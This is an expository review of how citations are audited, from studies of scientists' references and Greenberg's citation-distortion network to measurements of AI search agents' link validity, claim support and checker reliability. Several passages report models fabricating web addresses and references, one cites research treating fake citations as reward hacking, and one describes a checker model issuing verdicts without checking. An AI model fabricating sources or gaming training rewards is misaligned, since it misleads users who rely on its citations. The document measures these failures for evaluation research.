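Teplitskiy and colleagues call citations with little influence "rhetorical", but many of them may still be faithful. Suppose an author takes a disease's prevalence from a paper and uses it in one sentence of the introduction. The sentence relies entirely on that paper, but the author would rightly say that the paper had a very minor influence on the research. So the survey does not show that more than half of scientific citations are decorative.

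Teplitskiy and colleagues found that references to highly cited papers were more likely to have had a major influence on the work citing them. Their model puts the chance of major influence at 6.2 percent if the cited paper had one citation, 15.6 percent if it had 1,000 and 20.6 percent if it had 10,000. Citing authors also knew the contents of highly cited papers better and had discovered them earlier in their projects. These results are the opposite of what Gilbert's theory might suggest, which is that famous papers attract more of the rhetorical citations because their names carry more weight.

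An experiment within the survey suggests one reason. The researchers showed some authors how often the paper they were rating had been cited. This lowered the authors' opinion of the paper's overall quality if it was in the bottom half of its field, but made no substantial difference if it was in the top half. People who think less of a paper may read it less carefully, but the experiment tested only opinions, and all the authors had already cited the paper they rated.

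Earlier, preliminary results from a survey of thousands of authors had suggested the opposite. *Why (almost) Everything We Know About Citations is Wrong* reported that authors knew famous references less well and that highly cited works influenced them no more than obscure ones did. The 2022 results deserve more weight because they compare references cited by the same author, but the disagreement warrants some caution about the effect of status.

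Authors may also misremember or flatter themselves. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that this bias was small because showing respondents citation counts had no measurable effect on the influence they reported. But that only tests whether a paper's status swayed the answers, and authors who want to look diligent might overstate the influence of all their references equally. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted finished the survey, and those who take citing seriously may have been more willing to answer.

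Smaller studies also suggest that self-reports and textual analysis measure different things. *Dimensions of Citation Analysis* (1990) surveyed scientists who had cited papers from one biochemical laboratory, and argues that their reasons for citing a work did not match its role in their arguments. But *The Psychology of Referencing in Psychology Journal Articles* had 49 psychologists rate every reference in one of their own papers, and found that the location, frequency and length of a citation predicted its importance to them. The text gives some clues about influence, but they are not reliable enough to replace asking the researchers themselves.

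### How a claim became a fact

Surveys look at references one at a time, but a claim can also become accepted through many citations that may each seem reasonable. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that β amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, is abnormally present in and injures the muscles of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

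Four experimental papers supported the claim, but all came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six others weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. The four supportive papers still received 94 percent of the 214 citations to this evidence.

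Greenberg named several kinds of distortion, and grouped the last five in this table under "invention".

| Distortion | What authors do | Example from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignore papers that conflict with the claim | The six critical papers received 6% of citations to the experimental evidence |
| Amplification | Support the claim by citing papers with no data on it | Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of citation paths |
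| Citation diversion | Cite a paper but change its meaning | Three papers cited a study as confirmation, though it found no β amyloid in three of five patients |
| Citation transmutation | Turn a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Deposits that "may represent early changes" became deposits that do come early |
| Dead end citation | Cite a paper that does not address the claim | 9 of 37 citations for the claim that β amyloid builds up before other damage |
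| Back door invention | Present abstracts as peer-reviewed papers | 17 citations to 12 abstracts |
| Title invention | Announce an experimental result in a title without reporting the experiment | No count |

A citation path is a chain from one paper to a paper it cites, then to a paper which that one cites, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply quickly because a new paper extends every path that starts from the papers it cites. If a new review cites ten papers and 20 paths already start from each, the review adds 210 paths. The citation counts are a better guide to what authors believed, and they also favor support, with 636 supportive citations and only 21 critical ones.

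Greenberg also simulated what would have happened if every author who supported the claim had cited the critical evidence as well. Five of the six critical papers then became "authorities" by the same mathematical measure that had picked out the supportive ones. This suggests that selective citing was enough to make the claim look settled. Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true, and a study of one claim can't show how common the problem is. He also did most of the classification himself, although a colleague checked 17 percent of the papers, including all those with experimental data.

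An audit of individual citations would catch the diversions, transmutations and dead ends, because the cited paper does not support the statement. It would mostly miss citation bias and amplification. A review that repeats the claim does support it, so an auditor would at worst record a secondary error. Someone has to trace hundreds of citations back to the original data to discover that they rest on four papers from one laboratory. *Micropublications* proposes a data format that would make this easier by letting authors cite a specific claim instead of a whole article.

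### Applying these methods to search agents

Simkin and Roychowdhury had no record of what people read, so they had to infer it from misprints in citations. A search agent's log normally records which pages it retrieved, which makes this inference unnecessary. The main doubt about a search agent is whether the source made any difference to its answer, rather than whether it was opened, as with human authors.

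Copied errors can help show where an agent's claim came from. Suppose one page correctly gives a figure as 23 percent, a second page misreports it as 32, and the agent writes 32 but cites the first page. The figure didn't come from the cited page. If a person had done this, the second page would be the most likely source. A model, however, may have picked up the error in training from a page it never retrieved. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by planting a detail that the model cannot have seen before.

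Researchers should also separate whether a source influenced an answer from whether it supports the answer. Human authors have at least some memory of when they found a paper and how they used it. A model asked why it cited a page writes a new answer, which may not reflect the process that produced the citation. It is more useful to change or remove the source and run the same question again, which researchers can't do with a scientist's project.

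Gilbert's explanation applies only partly to AI search agents, because it depends on what authors want their readers to accept, and a model can cite decoratively without any such aim.

Tracing citations to their origin matters at least as much for web pages as for journal articles, because an answer with five links may depend entirely on one press release that all five pages repeat. It is also harder, because many web pages have no date or reference list. An auditor may have to infer who copied whom from shared errors and wording, though similar wording alone is weak evidence.

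## Checking whether cited pages support the claims

An auditor has to know whether the cited page supports a claim before tracing the claim to its origin. Checking by hand is slow. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) that Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, gave an average of 113 links per answer. Most researchers therefore use software for much of the work.

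The standard measures, citation recall and citation precision, date from the spring of 2023. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined them in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* and had 34 people apply them to four search products. A month later, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) automated both measures in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, using a language model to judge whether one text implies another, and released the method as a benchmark called ALCE. The systems tested in these papers are long obsolete, but later audits still follow roughly the same steps: split the answer into claims, match the claims with citations, fetch the pages, judge support and calculate a score.

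### From an answer to a score

Both 2023 papers mostly treated each sentence as one claim. This is easy to automate, but a sentence often makes several claims. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes breaking answers into smaller "atomic units". Finer splitting tends to raise the score. If a sentence contains three facts and its source backs two of them, the sentence fails as a single claim, but two of the three facts pass when checked separately.

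Auditors also have to decide which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues included every statement about the outside world, even obvious ones such as "the Pope is Catholic", and excluded only text such as questions to the user. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, 2026) included only statements relevant to the user's question. Software can also extract claims badly. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found that about 11 percent of the extracted claims were just fragments of references. The checker marked these as unsupported because they contained nothing to assess, until Jeong fixed the fault.

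The next step, matching claims with citations, is hard because a link at the end of a paragraph may cover one sentence or all of them. Liu and colleagues applied a citation only to the sentence containing it. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Suppose a paragraph of five sentences ends with one link, and the page supports only the last sentence. Under the first rule, the paragraph has one accurate citation and four uncited sentences, but under the second it has five claim-citation pairs, four of which fail.

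Then the software has to fetch the pages, and some don't load. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues could not retrieve about 15 percent of pages, some of which were behind paywalls, and excluded them from any calculation that needed the text. Excluding these pages makes a system with many dead links look better than it is. In their audit, 79 percent of the citations from GPT-5's deep research mode were accurate. If 15 percent of its citations led to unreadable pages and the researchers had counted these as failures, the figure would have been 67 percent.

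Counting every failed download as a bad citation would be misleading. Jeong's first check overstated the number of fabricated citations more than tenfold because it treated a database's temporary refusals as missing records. Rao and colleagues found that 99.7 percent of the pages that blocked their software were live.

The amount of text the checker reads also matters. Gao and colleagues divided their sources into 100-word passages, which are easy to check, while commercial products usually cite whole pages. A checker that sees only a short extract, like the one in the Claude Shannon example, may miss support elsewhere on the page. Jeong's checker read only the title and abstract of each cited paper. When 149 citations were tested against the full text, 16.1 percent of claims were unsupported, close to the 15.9 percent for the whole set, so the shortcut probably did little harm there. It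 could do more harm with long web pages that have no abstract.

A cited page often supports only part of a claim. Onweller and colleagues told the checker to answer yes or no, and to answer no if the facts were absent or uncertain. Liu and colleagues allowed full, partial or no support, and also asked whether all of a claim's citations together support it. In their example, a sentence says cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. One cited page covers only heart health and the other only cholesterol, so each gives partial support, but together they support the whole sentence.

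### Precision, recall and unsupported claims

Citation recall measures how much of an answer its citations support:

citation recall = claims that their own citations fully support / claims that need a source

Citation precision measures how many of the citations are good:

citation precision = (*F* + *P*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of citations, *F* is the number that fully support their claim, and *P* is the number that give useful partial support. Partial support counts as useful when a claim's citations fully support it together but none does so alone.

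The unsupported-claim rate, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used, takes into account every page that the answer lists, whether or not the answer cites it for that claim:

unsupported-claim rate = claims that no listed page supports / claims that need a source

Take an invented answer about a bridge. It makes ten claims and lists five pages, A to E.

| Claim | Cited pages | What the pages contain | Fully supported by its citations | Citations that count | Unsupported by all pages |
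|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The bridge opened in 1931 | A | A gives the date | Yes | 1 of 1 | No |
| 2. It is 412 metres long | A, B | Both give the length | Yes | 2 of 2 | No |
| 3. It carries trams and cyclists | B, C | B mentions only trams, C only cyclists | Yes | 2 of 2 | No |
| 4. It cost £2 million and took six years to build | A, D | A gives both facts, D only the cost | Yes | 1 of 2 | No |
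| 5. Ruth Hale designed it | D | D does not name the designer, but A does | No | 0 of 1 | No |
| 6. It closed in 2019 for 14 months | C | C gives the year, but no page gives the duration | No | 0 of 1 | Yes |
| 7. About 20,000 people cross it each day | E | E is a dead link, and no other page has a figure | No | 0 of 1 | Yes |
| 8. It is the city's oldest bridge | None | B confirms this | No | None | No |
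| 9. Residents call it the Harp | None | No page mentions the name | No | None | Yes |
| 10. It has floodlights | C | C describes them | Yes | 1 of 1 | No |

The three scores are:

- citation recall = 5 / 10 = 50%;
- citation precision = 7 / 11 = 64%;
- unsupported-claim rate = 3 / 10 = 30%.

Half of the claims lack full support from their own citations, but only 30 percent count as unsupported. The difference comes from the claims about the designer's name and the bridge's age. The answer doesn't cite pages A and B for these claims, but those pages confirm them, so a patient reader could still verify both.

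The scores depend heavily on the auditor's rules. If the auditor excludes the dead link, precision rises to 7/10 (70 percent). If partial support also counts, it rises to 90 percent. If the auditor keeps the dead link and requires each page to support the whole claim alone, precision falls to 45 percent. Three of the claims contain two facts each, and splitting them would raise recall from 50 to 62 percent. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared each claim with one page at a time, so they would also count the claim about trams and cyclists as unsupported, for a rate of 40 percent.

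ALCE's automatic measure of precision uses a program that rejects a citation if the page can't support the claim alone and the claim's other citations support it without that page. Suppose two pages each cover the first half of a claim and a third covers the second half. The program rejects both of the first two, because the claim is still supported if either one is removed, although it wouldn't be if both were. Liu and colleagues would accept all three.

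Neither recall nor precision is enough on its own. As Liu and colleagues point out, an answer that cited every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall but very low precision. Precision doesn't count uncited claims, and neither do audits of scientific papers.

A system can also do well on both and still be useless. Gao and colleagues showed that copying the top search result and citing it gives almost perfect citation scores. That is why ALCE also measures whether the answer is fluent and correct.

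### Working links and supported claims

Onweller and colleagues, who work at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured links and support separately. They gave 14 models a search tool and research questions from two existing benchmarks. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it backed the facts in the claim. Language models made the second and third decisions. These are the results for six of the models:

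| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Links from GPT-5.4 almost always lead to a relevant page, but the page supports the claim less than half the time. A reader who only skims the page would miss most of these failures because the topic is right.

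The ranking of individual models is less certain. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 questions, but the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth, such as 83.3 or 96.7 percent, which suggests about 30 questions per model. One of the three open models produced a cited report for only 17 percent of its questions, which would be five reports. The models also date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones.

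Jeong found the same gap in biomedicine, though a smaller share of citations failed outright. The audit covered 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while working on unsolved research questions. Only 0.7 percent of the citations did not lead to a real record. Of the rest, 15.9 percent gave the claim no support according to one checker, and 10.6 percent according to a second. In one case, a model stated that an mRNA vaccine was about 91 percent effective against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct and the model named the right trial in its text, but the citation's identifier was wrong.

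The failure rate here also depends heavily on how partial support is counted. Jeong's main checker found full support for 37.4 percent of the real citations and partial support for 46.7 percent. Counting partial support as failure raises the failure rate from 15.9 to 62.6 percent. Jeong's text also gives a partial share of 28.1 percent, but the three shares add up to 100 only with 46.7.

The result also depends on how the models are weighted, because one model, DeepSeek-V4, produced 72 percent of these citations and had the lowest failure rate. Giving the three models equal weight would almost double the share of citations with no support, to 30.0 percent. But that average is unreliable, because it depends heavily on a model with only 97 citations.

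Rao and colleagues examined only the links. They tested about 23,000 from ten systems and looked up the dead ones in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive had a copy, they classified the link as stale. If not, they concluded that the page had probably never existed and classified the link as fabricated. Depending on the system, 3 to 13 percent of links were fabricated by this test, and 5 to 18 percent were dead for either reason. Some of these systems therefore probably let the model write web addresses from memory instead of restricting it to retrieved pages.

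The fabrication rates that Rao and colleagues report could be too high, although they call them conservative lower bounds. The archive is incomplete, and if it never saved a real page that later disappeared, their method counts the link as fabricated. They also report that deep research agents fabricate 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for simpler search models. That comparison includes only two deep research agents, and almost three quarters of their links came from Google's, which fabricated 13.3 percent. OpenAI's fabricated 3.5 percent, a lower rate than most of the simpler models had.

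In a separate test of three models on questions written by experts, 8.2 percent of 168,021 links were dead. The rate varied by subject, from 5.4 percent in business to 11.4 percent in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4 percent of links were dead on health questions, compared with 4.0 percent on mathematics questions.

Developers can fix most dead links easily. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, the share of links that the tool confirmed as broken fell below 1 percent for two models and to about 2 percent for the third, GPT-5.1, counting fabricated links. The tool could not classify another 10 to 20 percent, most of which probably worked. But a model could still pass this test by replacing a dead link with a live page that doesn't support the claim. When Jeong had a language model write reference answers for the biomedical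 benchmark, almost all of the citations led to real papers, but about 74 percent of those papers did not support the claims.

### The effect of more searching

To test whether an agent that searches more finds better evidence, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as a web search. The table gives the share of citations that supported their claims.

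| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. The "42%" drop the paper highlights is the average of the two. But at every setting, at least 92 percent of links worked and led to pages on the right topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models are overloaded with information and mix up facts from different sources.

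That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. An agent with two tool calls may write a short answer with a few easy claims, while one with 150 may write a long report full of specific figures. In a longer report, the rule that extends a citation to earlier sentences could also create more failed pairs. The longer report could still contain more supported claims in total, even if they make up a smaller share.

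The size of the drop is also uncertain. In the main test, where the leading models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, the cited pages supported GPT-5.4's claims 47.7 percent of the time. That is higher than its rate in this experiment with any limit above two. Onweller and colleagues give no margins of error, so chance may explain part of the difference. Claude's steady decline is more convincing than GPT-5.4's sharp drop at the end.

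Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a different pattern in public products. In August 2025 they put 303 questions to search tools from five companies, using the same web pages as ordinary users. Some were debate questions, and others came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. They defined citation accuracy as the share of citations whose page supports the statement:

| Company | Accuracy in search mode | Accuracy in deep research mode |
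|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | 31.4% | 79.1% |
| You.com | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 58.0% |
| Microsoft | 65.8% | 62.1% |

Deep research did better in three of the four pairs, and much better with GPT-5. The two modes of a product differ in many ways besides the amount of searching, so the experiment by Onweller and colleagues is more direct evidence about search depth. But the GPT-5 result suggests that a well-designed system can search extensively without losing accuracy.

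The same audit reports unsupported-claim rates from 12.5 percent for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5 percent for Perplexity's. These figures deserve less trust because, for three of the seven systems in the audit's table, the share of unsupported statements and the share of relevant statements add up to exactly 100 percent. The two measures have different denominators, so there is no reason to expect that total, and some of the figures may be miscalculated.

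### Counting whole answers

Some audits report the share of answers with a problem, which is usually higher than the share of claims with one. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Their program, SourceCheckup, compared 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported. Doctors' independent assessments backed up the program's results.

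For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. If the unsupported statements were spread at random, 83 percent of answers with five statements would contain at least one. So unless the answers were very short, the unsupported statements must have been concentrated in some of them. According to Rao and colleagues, the models without web search also gave many invalid links, with only 40 to 70 percent valid.

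For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a 2025 audit by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 AI answers about the news. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of answers and at least one significant issue of any kind in 45 percent, according to EBU. The sourcing figure includes missing attributions as well as wrong or misleading ones, so it doesn't measure only whether cited pages support the claims. Google's Gemini also raised the figure considerably, with a rate of 72 percent compared with less than 25 percent for every other assistant, according to the full report by EBU and BBC.

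The journalists also assessed accuracy and context, which a support score leaves out. A page can fully support a claim and still be a poor source for it. For this reason, *Assessing Web Search Credibility* measures the credibility of cited sites separately. *When fluency outpaces provenance* argues that in health, a source's study design, date and population affect whether it is good enough for the reader's decision.

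### Comparing these rates with human errors

Jeong's results can't be soundly compared with the error rates for quotations in medical papers, because the two classify errors differently. The 16.9 percent of medical quotations that are wrong includes minor errors, whereas Jeong's 15.9 percent excludes partial support. The models' rate is about twice the 8.0 percent of medical quotations with a major error, and including partial support raises it to nearly four times the medical total. But partial support isn't necessarily equivalent to a minor error, since the claim may go far beyond the page.

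The claims also differ. Medical authors write about their own field and choose which statements need a reference. A search agent answers whatever the user asks, often cites a source for nearly every sentence, and draws on news sites and forums as well as journals. Jeong's questions were also unusually hard because they have no settled answers.

Error rates are calculated per quotation, reference, citation, claim or answer, depending on the study. The medical auditors excluded works they couldn't trace, whereas some AI audits count a dead link as a failure and others exclude it. Leaving the weakest claims uncited lowers the error rate per citation for both agents and human authors.

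The medical raters usually read the cited paper, whereas most of the AI audits used a language model to judge whether the source supported the claim, sometimes from an abstract. If the model is stricter than a medical rater, or misses support deep in a long page, some of the measured difference between human and AI citations will come from the checker.

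## How reliable the checkers are

A checker makes mistakes of its own, and they can look exactly like the mistakes it is meant to find. In January 2026, the information-systems researcher H. Kemal İlter reported being unable to trace 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models, and took this as evidence of widespread AI fabrication. A reader then asked how the figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of the failures. In November, İlter (2026) withdrew it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

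The original program extracted 5,514 strings from PDF files and classified 939 of them as "phantoms", meaning invented references. Software that converts PDFs to text often drops spaces. If the space after a DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) was missing, the program treated the next words as part of the DOI, failed to find it and recorded it as invented. The program also seems to have mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references, and it extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

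For the re-audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and traced what the 939 phantoms had been:

- 652 were real works that the new program found automatically;
- 42 were real works with a faulty identifier, web pages and similar material, or references that the program could not check;
- 37 needed a manual review, which found no fabrications;
- 208 matched no reference in the source files and were probably fragments of other text.

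The re-audit found only 13 fabricated citations among 9,012 checkable references, or 0.14 percent. The original program had caught none of them. Nine of the 13 combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. For example, one cites Self-Refine, a 2023 paper, with the correct identifier but invented authors and an altered title, so anyone who looks up the identifier will find a real paper.

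The new figure may be somewhat low. İlter's program accepted 8,645 references because their titles matched real works, and compared authors only for references that failed this test, so it would accept a real title with invented authors. No second person checked the verdicts. Still, the reference lists would have to contain about 1,500 fabrications to bring the rate back to 17 percent.

### Different checkers, different error rates

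Judging whether a source supports a claim takes more interpretation than judging whether the source exists. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses "faithfulness" to mean only support, compared five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. Four open models had written the answers, with and without the methods of two research systems, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The most lenient checker marked about 3 percent of the citations as unsupported, and the strictest marked about 18 percent.

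A checker's sensitivity is the share of bad citations it flags, and its specificity is the share of good citations it passes. Goo and colleagues measured both on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had already labelled. They count a supported citation as the positive result, so the table converts their figures to match the definitions above.

| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity |
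|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 90% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 46% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 30% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 25% |

On this test, the strict checkers catch nearly all bad citations but reject at least half of the good ones. Goo and colleagues conclude that false alarms account for much of the rise from 3 to 18 percent.

The checkers also flag different citations. Goo and colleagues compared three of them on 300 cited sentences, and their published rates imply that AttrScore flagged 13, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. AttrScore and GPT-4o shared only five flags. The paper's agreement score is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags, which is 10/33 or 0.30 for this pair. The other two pairs score 0.27 and 0.30. Agreement on which citations are supported is 0.90 to 0.96, but that is easy to reach when most citations pass.

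Some of the disagreement arises because some checkers are stricter than others. DeBERTa flagged four times as many citations as AttrScore, so their agreement could not have exceeded 0.39 even if DeBERTa had flagged everything that AttrScore did. But AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers, and their agreement could have reached 0.79, so they do disagree about which citations are bad.

Human checkers disagree too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and GPT-4o judged citations from 45 entries to a research competition as fully, partly or not supported. The people and the model gave the same label in 56 percent of 6,742 cases. The people found no support in 35 percent of these cases, and GPT-4o in 18 percent. When people saw GPT-4o's label before judging a separate set, agreement was 72 percent, but the label may have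 swayed them. Another person then re-assessed 537 pairs, and their agreement was low with both GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.27) and the first human (0.07).

Agreement can be much higher. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 between the small model GPT-4o mini and the majority view of three annotators on five citation-classification tasks. The annotators also agreed well among themselves, so those categories were probably easier to apply than degrees of support.

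Newer models haven't settled the matter. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight checkers on 624 claims with citations, many containing planted errors. One claim called the Taylor series a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as infinite. Leung and colleagues scored the checkers by F1, which combines precision and recall:

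F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision here is the share of the checker's "supported" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of supported claims that it recognises. The checkers scored between 0.65 and 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. The expensive models had no clear advantage over the cheap ones.

These scores can be no more reliable than the labels used to calculate them. Six models proposed the labels, and a person reviewed them and settled disagreements. Two of the six were also among the eight models tested. In the 115 cases where the six disagreed about whether a source supported a claim, each model agreed with the person only 43 to 67 percent of the time.

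F1 can also be misleadingly high for a lenient checker. Leung and colleagues separately asked whether each page was on the right topic, which was true for 79 percent of pages. A program that answered yes every time would have an F1 of 0.88 on that question, higher than six of the eight models.

### Setting a limit on missed errors

Goo and colleagues don't try to find a perfect checker. They use human labels to set the score below which an imperfect checker flags a citation:

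1. Collect *n* citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Have the checker score each one for how likely it is to be supported.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the *k*th as the threshold, where *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the share of unsupported citations that one is willing to miss.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 labelled citations and α = 0.10, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If a new unsupported citation resembles the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of 100 places in the ranking, so the checker has at least a 90 percent chance of flagging it. The system then looks for a better source among the retrieved passages, and leaves the claim for a person to review if it finds none.

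The method depends on how closely the bad citations used to set the threshold resemble the ones it has to catch. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using irrelevant passages from the same paper as the correct passage, which are fairly easy to reject. They then tested it on 71 harder cases, where the passage was on the right topic but did not support the claim. The threshold was meant to catch 90 percent of bad citations, but it caught only 37 percent of these. A new threshold restored the 90 percent rate, but it would flag about 46 percent of all the citations in the systems' answers.

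Goo and colleagues advise users to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalculate the threshold. But a sample of flagged citations leaves out the unsupported ones that the checker passed, which are the hardest to catch, so the new threshold would be too low. A random sample avoids this problem but takes far more labeling. If 5 percent of citations are unsupported, someone has to label about 4,000 to find 200 unsupported ones.

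### Errors that language models miss

A checker's overall score doesn't show which kinds of error it misses. Liu and colleagues asked eight language models to label each citation in VeriCite as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. The table shows the range of F1 scores when the models reasoned before answering.

| Category | Citations | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Evidence | 431 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
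| Correct | 504 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Numeric Error | 85 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Opposite | 92 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Tortured Phrase | 47 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| Entity Error | 116 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Over-Generalization | 74 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Over-Specific | 61 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Partial Evidence | 25 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Other | 18 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The models detect when a source has nothing to do with the claim, but are much worse at identifying claims that stretch a finding or go partly beyond it. Their low scores don't necessarily mean that they rate these claims as supported, since a model may detect a problem but choose the wrong category. Still, an audit that reports partial support separately needs a checker that can identify it.

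Averaged over the ten categories, the models' F1 scores range from 0.47 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues merged the nine kinds of error into one, so that each citation was either correct or incorrect, and reported averages of 0.92 to 0.97. Those averages are inconsistent with the table. Merging the errors doesn't change which citations a model called correct, so the F1 for "Correct" must stay between 0.78 and 0.86. Even with a perfect score for the merged category, the average could not exceed 0.93. Given the number of citations of each kind, the real averages are probably between 0.80 and 0.90.

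The two-way task is much easier than the ten-way task, partly because almost half of VeriCite's incorrect citations have no evidence. Reasoning before answering raised the average score by 13 points on the ten-way task, but by only 1.4 points across the reported two-way scores.

Some models detected an error but treated it as acceptable. Qwen-3.6-Plus detected that a citing sentence had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning", but called this a minor typo and accepted the citation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 correctly calculated a difference of 278 annotations, then accepted the claim of 300 as a reasonable approximation. Many readers would also accept this rounding, but an auditor who wouldn't has to specify how much rounding the checker should allow.

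### Testing a checker before and during an audit

A high rate of agreement with human labels means little if a trivial checker would do almost as well. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) studied how training affects fabricated citations and used a checker to identify them. The checker looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search then reviewed those that the databases had not confirmed. On 50 citations that Naboulsi had labelled by hand, the checker was right about 48, or 96 percent, which was above the 90 percent threshold set in advance. But 44 of the 50 were real, so a program that always answered "real" would have scored 88 percent.

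Naboulsi then labelled 150 citations from the main study, deliberately including more fabrications. The checker's accuracy, weighted for how the sample was drawn, was 72 percent, compared with 55 percent for always answering "real". The checker caught 78 percent of the fabrications, and 78 percent of the citations it called fabricated really were. This is a much better test than the first, although Naboulsi alone labelled the citations.

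The second sample also revealed a fault in the database lookup. The language model had not reviewed citations that the databases marked as real, and only 12 of the 20 such citations in the sample were classified correctly. Naboulsi had the model judge 6,852 of these citations and reports results with and without the correction. İlter's re-audit also relies on unreviewed database matches, but it covers published papers, where fabrications are probably much rarer than in model answers written without search.

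A checker can change during an audit. Naboulsi's language model judged 31,980 citations, and its behaviour shifted twice along the way:

| Part of the run | Citations | Judged without any recorded checking | Called fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16,500 | 1.6% | 36.9% |
| Second | 7,500 | 12.9% | 49.1% |
| Third | 7,980 | 1.1% | 49.8% |

The mix of citations was almost the same throughout. In the second part, the model more often gave a verdict without checking anything. It resumed checking in the third part, but the share of citations it called fabricated stayed high.

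To separate changes in the checker from changes in the citations, Naboulsi had the model rejudge 250 citations from each of the first two parts with the same prompts. In the first part's sample, the number judged fabricated rose from 83 to 111, and almost all of the increase came from citations the model had earlier judged unverifiable. Only nine of the 500 verdicts across both samples switched between real and fabricated. The model had become more likely to treat a failed search as proof of fabrication, and Naboulsi could not establish why.

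Blocked pages instead push verdicts towards "unverifiable". The model judged 6,852 citations after the database fault came to light and called 188 of them (2.7 percent) unverifiable. In 45 of these cases it mentioned that a site had refused access, but the true number may be higher because a model can hit a paywall without mentioning it. The unverifiable rate was 3.6 percent for medical citations and 2.2 percent for academic ones, probably in part because medical publishers block more visitors. If auditors exclude unverifiable citations, they lose more data in some fields than in others.

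### Correcting a measured error rate

If auditors know a checker's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate the true error rate from the measured one. Let *e* be the true share of bad citations and *m* the share that the checker flags. It flags bad citations at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and wrongly flags good ones at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

*m* = sensitivity × *e* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *e*)

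Collecting the terms in *e* gives

*m* = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *e* + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

***e* = (*m* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

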